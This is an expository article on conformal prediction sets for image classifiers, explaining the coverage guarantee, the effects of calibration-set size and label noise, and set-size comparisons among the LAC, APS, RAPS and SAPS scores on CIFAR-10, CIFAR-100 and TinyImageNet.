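# Conformal prediction sets as a safety tool for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

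## Image classifiers, the three benchmarks and the idea of a prediction set

A conformal prediction set is a list of labels that an image classifier returns instead of a single answer. The user picks a rate, such as 90%, and the method builds the lists so that they contain the correct label at least that often, averaged over many images. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. A later variant, split conformal prediction, can be added to an already trained neural network with little extra computation. Much of the experimental work on images uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, three public collections of small pictures.

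*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) explains the appeal of prediction sets with a doctor who consults a diagnostic classifier. The most likely diagnosis may be a stomach ache, but the doctor also has to rule out stomach cancer, and a single best guess is little help with that. A short list that contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time is more useful, although the 90% is an average over all patients and may not hold for those who have cancer.

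### How a classifier arrives at a probability

A classifier for K classes takes the pixel values of an image and computes K scores, one for each label, which practitioners call logits. For a CIFAR picture the input is 3,072 numbers: 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. The logits can be any real numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Writing z_k for the logit of label k, the probability of that label is

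p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

Given a blurry photograph of an animal with pointed ears, a CIFAR-10 classifier might compute a logit of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight labels. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 70% for cat, 26% for dog and about half a percent for each remaining label. If the classifier has to name one label, it returns "cat" with 70% confidence, and it is wrong if the animal is a dog.

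Softmax does not ensure that answers given a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 105, 104 and 100 yield the same probabilities as 5, 4 and 0. The probabilities must also sum to one over the available labels. CIFAR-10 has no label for a bicycle, but a classifier given a photograph of one still divides 100% among the ten classes and can assign most of it to one of them.

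Training can make the problem worse. The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded label. Once the network ranks the right label first on a training image, scaling up its logits lowers the penalty further. Doubling the logits in the example raises the probability of cat from 70% to 88%, and tripling them raises it to 95%. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with higher confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues take it as established that the probabilities from convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, are incorrect. They add that the small probabilities low in the ranking are often badly off as well, which matters for any method that returns more than one label.

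### The three datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by labelling parts of the much larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky describes them in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as completely mutually exclusive: "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Excluding pickup trucks keeps one obvious source of ambiguity out of the data. A road camera would still capture them, which is one reason to be careful about applying CIFAR-10 results to deployed systems.

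CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but divides them into 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. Krizhevsky groups the classes into 20 superclasses of five. One superclass consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, and another of baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Many of these distinctions are hard to see at 32 × 32 pixels, and a list such as {maple, oak} may be the most specific answer that a picture can support.

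TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet-1k, a standard computer vision benchmark with 1,000 classes. It keeps 200 of those classes and shrinks the images to 64 × 64 pixels; most of the originals are larger than 224 × 224. The shrinking blurs the images and makes them harder to classify (*Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization of Deep Learning*, 2026). Each class has 500 training images, 50 official validation images and 50 test images.

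| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Held-out images | 10,000 test | 10,000 test | 10,000 validation, 10,000 test |
| Held-out images per class | 1,000 | 100 | 50 validation, 50 test |

The last row limits what an experiment can establish about a single class. With 50 images of a class, each image accounts for two percentage points of any rate measured for that class. Conformal methods also need some of the held-out images for calibration, which leaves fewer for measurement.

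These datasets are old and small by current standards, and researchers still use them largely because experiments on them are quick. *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 as a tool for validating new algorithms rapidly, and *GMAR* (2025), a paper on interpreting vision models, gives TinyImageNet's compact size as the reason for choosing it. Researchers also use these datasets to make their results comparable with earlier work. *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation* (2026), for example, reports experiments on the same three datasets.

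A fixed pool of 10,000 labelled images is especially useful in conformal prediction because experiments can be repeated on new splits with little extra computation. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, ran each classifier over such a pool once and stored the probabilities. They reused these for ten random splits, each with 5,000 images for calibration and 1,000 others for evaluation. The repetitions show how much the results vary with the choice of images, but not how much they would vary if the network were retrained.

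How hard the benchmarks are depends on the classifier. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100 for a network with seven billion parameters that learned general visual features without labels. Its developers then kept the network fixed and trained only a simple linear classifier on top. For TinyImageNet, the OpenCodePapers leaderboard *image classification on tiny imagenet 1* lists 87.52% for MANO-tiny, a network from July 2025, and 91.90% for a larger network from March 2023.

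Conformal experiments often use much weaker classifiers. Chau and colleagues used small versions of ResNet, a widely used family of convolutional networks, which reached 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 68.83% on CIFAR-100 and 63.24% on TinyImageNet. Their network misclassified about 31% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 4% for the DINOv3 classifier. A result about prediction sets on CIFAR-100 applies to the particular classifier tested, and another classifier can give very different results.

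### Prediction sets, coverage and set size

For the animal with pointed ears, a prediction set would be {cat, dog}. It leaves the choice between the two open and excludes the other eight labels. For a sharp photograph of a ship, the set might be {ship}, a singleton, meaning a set with exactly one label.

Coverage and set size describe how well prediction sets perform. Coverage is the share of images whose recorded label is in their prediction set. If a classifier returns sets for 10,000 test images and 9,000 of the sets contain the recorded label, coverage is 90%. The recorded label counts even when it is wrong, so if a person labelled a dog as a cat by mistake, the set {dog} is a miss. Set size is the number of labels in a set, usually reported as an average over the test images.

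The user of a conformal method fixes the coverage in advance by choosing an error rate α, the share of misses that is acceptable. In the notation of Angelopoulos and colleagues, X is an image, Y its label and C(X) the prediction set, and the requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 10%, the target coverage is 90%. The probability in this formula is taken over images and labels together, so it describes average coverage across images and does not guarantee coverage for any particular image.

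Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A system that returns all ten CIFAR-10 labels for every image has 100% coverage, but its output carries no information. A system that returns all ten labels for a random 90% of images and an empty set for the rest meets a 90% target without using the images, with an average set size of nine.

Small prediction sets are easy to produce if coverage doesn't matter, because an ordinary classifier already returns one label per image. The coverage of these one-label sets is the classifier's accuracy. For Chau and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network that is 68.83%, so a method that aims for 90% coverage has to add labels, and the question is how few it needs and on which images. Their CIFAR-10 network's top label is correct for 94.37% of images, so a method that aims for exactly 90% will leave some sets empty.

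Raising coverage therefore tends to make the sets larger, so a figure for either coverage or size means little without the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require what they call adaptiveness, which means that the sets should be smaller for easy images than for hard ones. A system that always returned the five most probable labels might reach its coverage target, but the user could not tell from the size of the set whether the image was clear or confusing.

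### Coverage is different from probability calibration

An older way to make a classifier's uncertainty useful is to correct its probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Confusingly, conformal prediction also has a "calibration set", a batch of labelled images kept out of training. A conformal method uses these images to decide how many labels to include in a prediction set, and it does not need the classifier's probabilities to be accurate.

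A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. For example, the CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 images of each class, so a classifier that assigns 10% to every label for every picture is right about each label exactly 10% of the time. A prediction set built from it needs nine labels to reach 90% coverage. A very overconfident network can still produce sets with 90% coverage if someone chose the cut-off by checking it against held-out images.

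Angelopoulos and colleagues show the connection with a method they call "naive", which adds labels from the most probable downwards until their probabilities sum to 90%. These sets would contain the right label at least 90% of the time if all the probabilities were correct, but they aren't, so the sets miss the target. Conformal prediction keeps the same probabilities and changes the cut-off. If sets that sum to 93% contain the right label for 90% of the held-out images, the method uses 93%. The only other adjustment is a small correction for the limited number of held-out images.

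The cat-or-dog picture shows how sensitive the naive sets are to the scale of the logits, even though scaling leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged. With the original logits of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for each of the others, cat and dog together reach 96%, and the set is {cat, dog}. If the logits are tripled, cat alone has 95%, so dog drops out. If they are halved, the probabilities become 44% for cat, 27% for dog and 3.6% for each of the others, and the naive method needs eight labels to reach 90%.

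Halving the logits is an example of temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate probabilities and a one-parameter form of the older Platt scaling. The user divides all logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities best fit a batch of held-out labelled images. This never changes the top answer and takes almost no computation. But one number cannot correct errors that differ from label to label, and Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that Platt scaling has no formal guarantee. Even if the temperature fits the held-out images well, sets built from the new probabilities may still fall short of 90% coverage on new images.

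A deep ensemble requires more computation. Researchers train several networks separately, usually from different random starting points, and average their probabilities. When the networks disagree about a picture, the averaged distribution is flatter. The average often reflects uncertainty better than the output of any single network, but no theorem guarantees how often a prediction set built from it will contain the right label, because all the networks can make the same mistake.

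Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution and average the predictions over the distribution of weights. This requires changing the training procedure, and for large networks researchers have to approximate the distribution. The resulting probabilities are only as good as the starting assumptions and the approximation, and they do not guarantee coverage on a finite number of real images.

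None of these techniques has a finite-sample coverage guarantee, which is a proof that sets built with the labelled images available, perhaps a thousand of them, will contain the correct label at the chosen rate on new images from the same source. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee for any classifier, however poor its probabilities. It can also start from the output of the other techniques, and Angelopoulos and colleagues apply Platt scaling before their conformal step. The quality of the probabilities then affects the size of the sets, while the coverage guarantee comes from the held-out images.

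## What the coverage guarantee says and why it holds

Split conformal prediction starts from a trained classifier and n labelled images that played no part in its training. It also needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a label fits an image according to the classifier. A simple choice is one minus the label's probability, so a label with a probability of 70% has a score of 0.30. The choice of score affects the size of the sets, but the procedure is always the same:

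1. Train the classifier, then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the n calibration images, compute the score of the recorded label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new image, compute the score of every label and return all labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

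According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced this version in 2002. It grew out of papers by Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders in 1999. The earlier method, now called full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration images but requires far more computation.

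### An example with nine scores

Suppose nine calibration images have scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.18, 0.33, 0.52, 0.78 and 0.95, and the user accepts an error rate of α = 0.2. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.78. The prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 22%. For the animal with pointed ears, cat has a score of 0.30 and dog 0.74, while the other eight labels all score above 0.99, so the set is {cat, dog}.

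The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new image along with the n calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. The 900th would give an average coverage of 900/1,001, or 89.9%, just short of the 90% target.

If the calibration set is too small for the coverage target, the prediction sets can't exclude any labels. With eight images and α = 0.1, for example, k is 9, but there is no ninth score. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so every set contains every label. Excluding any label therefore requires at least nine calibration images for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

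### The proof

Adding the new image, with its recorded label, to the nine calibration images gives ten scores. The new label has a score even though nobody knows the label yet. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the ten images would not change their joint probability. If that holds, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth.

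The recorded label of the new image enters the prediction set if its score is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration score. That happens when at most seven calibration scores are below the new score, putting it among the eight lowest of the ten scores. All ten ranks are equally likely, so the probability that the set contains the recorded label is 80%.

With n calibration images the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than one to k, which also gives an upper bound:

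1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

For 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, average coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%.

The lower bound still holds when scores tie, because a label whose score equals the threshold enters the set. But ties can push coverage above the upper bound. For example, a classifier that assigns 10% to every CIFAR-10 label for every image always produces a score of 0.9. The threshold is then 0.9, so all ten labels enter every set and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates account for this by adding to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Breaking ties at random restores the tighter bound, though Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that practitioners usually skip this step.

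The proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

### What has to be exchangeable

Images drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. So are images drawn at random, without replacement, from a fixed pool, whatever the pool contains. Most benchmark experiments draw images the second way, by randomly splitting the pool into calibration and evaluation images.

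When an experiment randomly splits images into calibration and test sets, it makes them exchangeable, so finding 90% coverage for standard conformal prediction confirms the theorem under a condition the researchers created. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeated random splits to find programming mistakes. Nobody shuffles the images from a deployed camera with the calibration images, so exchangeability is an assumption that can fail in deployment.

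The training images can come from a different source, because the proof only requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable once the classifier is fixed. But the calibration images must not include any that the network was trained on. Networks fit their training images better than new images, so the calibration scores would be too low, which would make the threshold too low as well.

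Using the calibration images to choose between classifiers is a subtler mistake. In an exercise by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, someone picks whichever of two trained models has the smaller error on the calibration data, then computes the threshold from the same data. This choice favours a model that happened to do well on those particular examples, so the guarantee no longer holds. Choosing the model with a separate batch of labelled images avoids the problem.

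### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The probability in the guarantee is an average over both new images and possible calibration sets. A user normally has only one calibration set, which determines the threshold. With that threshold, the long-run coverage on new images is a fixed number that may be above or below the target.

Vovk worked out in 2012 how this number varies. For each calibration score, consider the share of all images from the source whose score is no higher. If the images are independent draws and ties don't occur, these shares behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of them, and it follows what statisticians call a Beta distribution, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is close to

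√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

For a 90% target, this gives:

| Calibration images | Score used as threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 90.0% | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.95 points |
| 4,500 | 4,051st smallest | 90.0% | 0.45 points |

Halving the variation in coverage takes about four times as many calibration images. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. Even so, the Beta distribution implies that someone who deploys a single classifier calibrated on 1,000 images has about a 48% chance of being slightly under the 90% target.

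A user who finds that unacceptable can choose a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe how to set it so that coverage reaches the target for, say, 95% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is roughly the 916th smallest score, compared with the 901st in the standard method. This makes the prediction sets somewhat larger. The stricter version also requires independent draws from one source, not just exchangeability.

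Measured coverage varies more than the table suggests because it is measured on a limited number of images. With a 90% target and a split like Chau and colleagues' (5,000 calibration and 1,000 evaluation images), the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 1.04 percentage points, mostly due to the evaluation images. A single result of 89% would therefore be unremarkable. Averaging over ten splits helps, but the splits are not independent experiments because they reuse the same pool of images.

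### Wrong labels in the test sets

The scores in step 2 use recorded labels, so the guarantee applies to the label that the dataset's labelling process would record for a new image. If that process makes mistakes, the prediction sets can contain the correct label more or less often than the recorded one.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted label errors in test sets. They flagged suspicious labels by comparing each recorded label with the predictions of a network that had not trained on that image. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image from the CIFAR test sets, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

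In one study, an algorithm flagged 275 CIFAR-10 test images as possible label errors, and human reviewers confirmed 54, or 0.54% of the test set. On CIFAR-100 it flagged 2,235 and reviewers confirmed 585, or 5.85%. The real numbers may be higher, because nobody checked the images the algorithm did not flag. The study did not examine TinyImageNet, but it confirmed label errors in 5.83% of the validation images in ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet's classes.

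If 90% of sets contain the recorded label and 5.85% of recorded labels are wrong, then at least 84.15% of sets contain the correct label. Coverage would be that low only if every mislabelled image's set included the wrong label and left out the correct one. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 89.46%. Both lower bounds could be too high, because the error counts are minimums.

The calculation also assumes that each image has one correct label. For 318 of the 585 errors on CIFAR-100, a majority of the workers preferred the label suggested by the algorithm. For another 210, there was no majority. On CIFAR-10, there was no majority for 32 of the 54 errors.

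### Images on which people disagree

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. They asked 2,571 people to sort 200 images each into the ten classes, and excluded 14 who did badly on obvious images inserted as attention checks. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary.

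Suppose 60% of people call a picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. Whether the prediction set {cat} covers the picture's label depends on how labels are chosen. If the calibration labels are majority votes, the guarantee applies to the majority vote, which {cat} covers. If each calibration label comes from one randomly chosen person, the guarantee applies to such a person's answer, which {cat} misses 40% of the time.

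Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated prediction sets from a small ResNet to a 90% coverage target, using a single CIFAR-10H annotator whose labels were wrong for about 5% of images. They then measured how often the sets contained the majority-vote label. Over 30 repetitions, coverage was about 93%. Calibrating on majority votes instead gave the expected 90%, with smaller sets.

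Coverage rose because a wrong label usually has a low probability and therefore a high score. High scores among the calibration images raise the threshold, which admits more labels for every new image.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when mistakes are completely random. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that a random label replaces the correct one with probability ε. Coverage of the recorded label is then a weighted average:

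recorded-label coverage = (1 − ε) × correct-label coverage + ε × random-label coverage.

If sets on CIFAR-10 contain one label on average, a random label is in the set 10% of the time. With ε = 5% and recorded-label coverage of 90%, correct-label coverage is then 94.2%. Einbinder and colleagues found about 94% in a simulation with ten classes and random mistakes at this rate. Human mistakes are less random. Both people and classifiers confuse cats with dogs, which is probably why the real annotator's labels raised coverage a little less.

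Einbinder and colleagues conclude from such results that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels. That is too reassuring for safety applications, because coverage of the correct label fell when they simulated labellers mistaking the rarest class for the most common one. A classifier trained on such labels learns the mistake. It gives the wrong label a high probability, so the wrong label has a low score and does not raise the threshold. They note that this could happen in medical data if a few abnormal cases, which a safety tool most needs to catch, are recorded as normal.

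They also prove that for any labelling noise there is some score with which calibrating on noisy labels gives lower coverage than calibrating on clean ones, so extending the guarantee to the correct labels requires extra assumptions. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) states the kind of assumption needed, which is roughly that the scores of the noisy labels tend to be at least as high as those of the correct ones.

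When noise does raise coverage, the sets are larger than necessary, and several methods try to shrink them. If ε is known, a user can solve the weighted average above for the threshold that gives correct labels 90% coverage. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) tests a related correction on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. Standard sets covered considerably more than 90% on the noisy labels, while the corrected sets came very close to the target. However, the experiment used clean labels to estimate the pattern of mistakes, and a user with only noisy data would not have them.

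*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) uses a simpler noise model, in which every wrong label is equally likely. Its test data have one label per CIFAR-10H image, drawn in proportion to the annotators' answers, and about 4.6% of these labels differ from the true label. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) instead removes suspicious images before calibration. On CIFAR-10H, calibrating on the remaining images gave smaller prediction sets than calibrating with the original noisy labels at every calibration size tested, from 500 to 9,500 images.

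### Full conformal prediction

Images set aside for calibration can't help to train the classifier. Full conformal prediction avoids this loss by using all n labelled images for both purposes. For a new image, it tries out each possible label in turn:

1. Add the new image to the labelled data, with the candidate label attached.
2. Train a classifier on all n + 1 images.
3. Compute the scores of all n + 1 images with this classifier.
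4. Keep the candidate label if its score is no higher than the k-th smallest of the other n, with k as before.

When the candidate label is the recorded label, the new image is treated exactly like the others. If the training method ignores the order of the data, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, and the rank argument applies unchanged. The classifiers trained with other candidate labels affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

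The obstacle is the amount of training required. Each test image needs one training run per label, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 would need a million runs.

With independent draws and a large calibration set, the Beta distribution implies that a split predictor's coverage is very likely to be close to the target. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that full conformal prediction has no such guarantee in general. They construct a score that gives zero coverage on about a share α of datasets, even though the average over datasets still meets the target. The score is highly artificial, and they expect that ordinary scores will often behave well.

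In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) made the full method fast enough for image classification with up to 1,000 classes. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a husky". CLIP needs no labelled examples to do this, so all the labelled images remain available for calibration.

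Two changes reduce the computation. First, a fast conformal predictor based on CLIP's own probabilities discards labels that clearly don't fit, and the full method examines only the rest. The first stage has an error rate of 0.5% and the second 9.5%. Even if the two stages never fail on the same image, the total is at most 10%, so the combination keeps the 90% guarantee. Second, CLIP's image features stay fixed, and only a linear classifier on top of them is trained. A formula updates this classifier when one image is added, which avoids retraining it.

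On ImageNet, the full method with ordinary training would take an estimated 500 seconds per image. The fast classifier cuts this to about 0.33 seconds, and discarding labels first cuts it further to about 0.03 seconds, on a single NVIDIA A100 processor.

The experiments covered 11 datasets, including ImageNet but neither CIFAR nor TinyImageNet, with an average of 16 labelled images per class. The split method had to divide these between training and calibration. With a 90% target and 50 repetitions, the averages over the datasets were:

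| | Split | Full | Full, after discarding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 90.7% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Runs with coverage of at least 89.5% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Mean set size | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Median set size | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Singletons | 64.0% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The full method returns more singletons but also some very large sets, so the mean size hardly changes. Its coverage varied less between runs than the split method's. The share of runs with coverage near or above the target improved mainly in the two-stage version, which Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu attribute to its slightly higher average coverage. With a 95% target, that share was 88.7% for the two-stage version and 79.5% for the split method.

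The coverage guarantee is proven for the two-stage design, but the proof no longer applies when the design is combined with the fast classifier. To keep its calculations stable, this classifier uses a correction computed from the calibration images alone, so it does not treat the new image exactly like the others. In tests on ten of the datasets, recomputing everything from scratch made almost no difference.

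A larger problem appeared with only four labelled images per class, where average coverage fell to 88.2%, or 88.3% when everything was recomputed. A method that meets the theorem's conditions has an average coverage of at least 90%. The gap looks too large to be chance, so the experiment probably violated at least one condition. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu leave the explanation to future work.

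Full conformal prediction is less useful for the CIFAR datasets, because researchers can calibrate on half of the test images without reducing the training set. With 5,000 calibration images, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.4 percentage points. The full method is more useful where labels are scarce, as they often are in medicine, but the result with four images per class is a reason to check its coverage there too.

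## How the scoring rule and the classifier determine set size

The coverage guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, but some scores produce far larger sets than others at the same coverage target. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a 90% target, sets average ten labels with one widely used score and between two and three with another. Set size also depends on the classifier, because the score is computed only from the network's ranking of the labels and their probabilities.

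### Four scores

The score from the earlier worked example, one minus the label's probability, goes by the name LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier":

LAC(y) = 1 − p_y.

A LAC set contains every label whose probability reaches a cut-off that is the same for all images. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) notes that LAC gives the smallest average set size if the classifier's probabilities are correct. Each label in a set adds one to the total size and adds its own probability to the expected coverage, so admitting the most probable labels, whichever images they belong to, reaches 90% coverage with the fewest labels.

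This treats confusing images harshly. If five labels each have a probability of 20% and the cut-off is 25%, the set is empty. Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès designed adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020 to give such images longer lists. APS is the conformal version of the "naive" method, which adds up probabilities from the top of the ranking. Write p_(1) for the largest probability, p_(2) for the next, and r for the rank of label y. Then

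APS(y) = p_(1) + … + p_(r−1) + u · p_(r),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each image.

Angelopoulos and colleagues added a penalty for labels far down the ranking and called the result regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS):

RAPS(y) = APS(y) + λ · max(0, r − k_reg).

The user chooses λ, the penalty per rank, and k_reg, the rank after which the penalty starts.

Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, went further and discarded every probability except the largest. Their score, sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS), is

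SAPS(y) = u · p_(1) for the top label, and p_(1) + (r − 2 + u) · λ for all others.

Below the top label, each step down the ranking costs the same amount λ, whatever probability the network gave.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.15 for deer and 0.05 for frog. The table uses u = 1, λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 1, with thresholds invented for the example. In practice, each score needs its own threshold from the calibration images because the scores have different scales.

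| | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Deer | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Frog | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Assumed threshold | | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Prediction set | | cat, dog | cat, dog, deer | cat, dog | cat, dog |

With a random u, the APS score of frog is 0.95 + 0.05u, so frog enters the APS set whenever u is 0.2 or less. Two identical images can therefore receive different sets.

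The scores differ much more when there are many classes. Suppose the top label for a CIFAR-100 image has a probability of 0.60 and the other 99 labels share the remaining 0.40 equally. With the same settings and thresholds, LAC and SAPS return one label, RAPS returns four and APS returns 90. The APS set is so large because each extra label adds only 0.004 to the running total, so 89 extra labels are needed to bring it close to 0.96.

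Real networks produce long tails of this kind, and the order of labels within them is largely random. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the permutation problem. If the correct label lies deep in the tail for 5% of the calibration images, a 95% target forces APS to include much of the tail for other images too. A penalty prevents this. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a 90% target and k_reg = 1, the average set size was 11.2 labels without a penalty, 3.6 with λ = 0.01 and 2.1 with λ = 0.2.

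To test whether APS needs the probabilities, Huang and colleagues replaced every probability in its formula with the same constant, which leaves only the label's rank. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the average set shrank from 88.18 labels to 6.33. But a score that uses only ranks gives every image almost the same number of labels, which is a serious weakness. SAPS keeps the top probability so that clear images can still get smaller sets than confusing ones. Keeping more of the probabilities usually made the sets larger. With a ResNeXt-101 network, the average was 1.80 labels when the score used only the top probability and 2.42 when it used the top five.

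### Measured sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Huang and colleagues compared APS, RAPS and SAPS on eight classifiers for each CIFAR dataset. They fine-tuned most of these from versions trained on ImageNet, and applied temperature scaling to every classifier. In each of ten trials, they split the 10,000 test images evenly between calibration and evaluation. The results are medians over these trials, and coverage was close to the target throughout.

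| Average set size | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-10, 95% | CIFAR-100, 90% | CIFAR-100, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, APS | 2.42 | 3.12 | 10.03 | 16.76 |
| ResNet-18, RAPS | 2.29 | 3.12 | 2.72 | 5.88 |
| ResNet-18, SAPS | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.41 | 4.96 |
| Eight models, APS | 1.97 | 2.54 | 7.88 | 13.74 |
| Eight models, RAPS | 1.79 | 2.39 | 2.99 | 6.42 |
| Eight models, SAPS | 1.63 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 5.53 |

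On CIFAR-100, replacing APS with either of the other scores removes most of the excess labels. The choice of score matters much less on CIFAR-10, where the tail has only a few labels. For the ResNet-18 at 95% coverage, all three scores give nearly the same set size.

The advantage of SAPS over RAPS is less certain than the table makes it look. Huang and colleagues also ran RAPS with k_reg fixed at 1, so that the penalty starts right after the top label, as it does in SAPS. At 90% coverage on CIFAR-100, this version gave smaller sets than SAPS for five of the eight models. Its average was 2.79 labels, so this setting accounts for well over half of the original gap between RAPS and SAPS. SAPS still had the smaller average because the differences were larger on the other three models. On CIFAR-10 the two scores were nearly equal, at 1.62 and 1.63 labels. At 95% coverage on CIFAR-100, SAPS gave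 smaller sets for seven of the eight models.

That comparison omits LAC. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (Jia, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports CIFAR-100 results for LAC and APS with the same networks. At 90% coverage, a ResNet's sets averaged 3.39 labels with LAC and 3.98 with APS. For a DenseNet, another convolutional design, the averages were 2.59 and 3.38. LAC's sets were thus 15% to 23% smaller. People still use APS partly because its coverage tends to be more even across different kinds of image.

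Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, tested a wider range of scores on both CIFAR datasets. The main experiments used a ResNet-50 with 10,000 images for calibration and another 10,000 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. Boman averaged the set size over target error rates from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate, which was 3.07% on CIFAR-10 and 15.27% on CIFAR-100. This average includes very strict targets that require large sets, so it is not comparable with a set size at 90% coverage.

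| Score (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| APS, random u | 1.58 | 18.21 |
| APS, u = 0.001 | 1.19 | 6.71 |
| RAPS, u = 0.001 | 1.35 | 4.92 |
| SAPS, u = 0.001 | 1.26 | 4.75 |
| Distance to the label | 1.14 | 5.57 |
| Distance to the class average | 1.08 | 2.78 |

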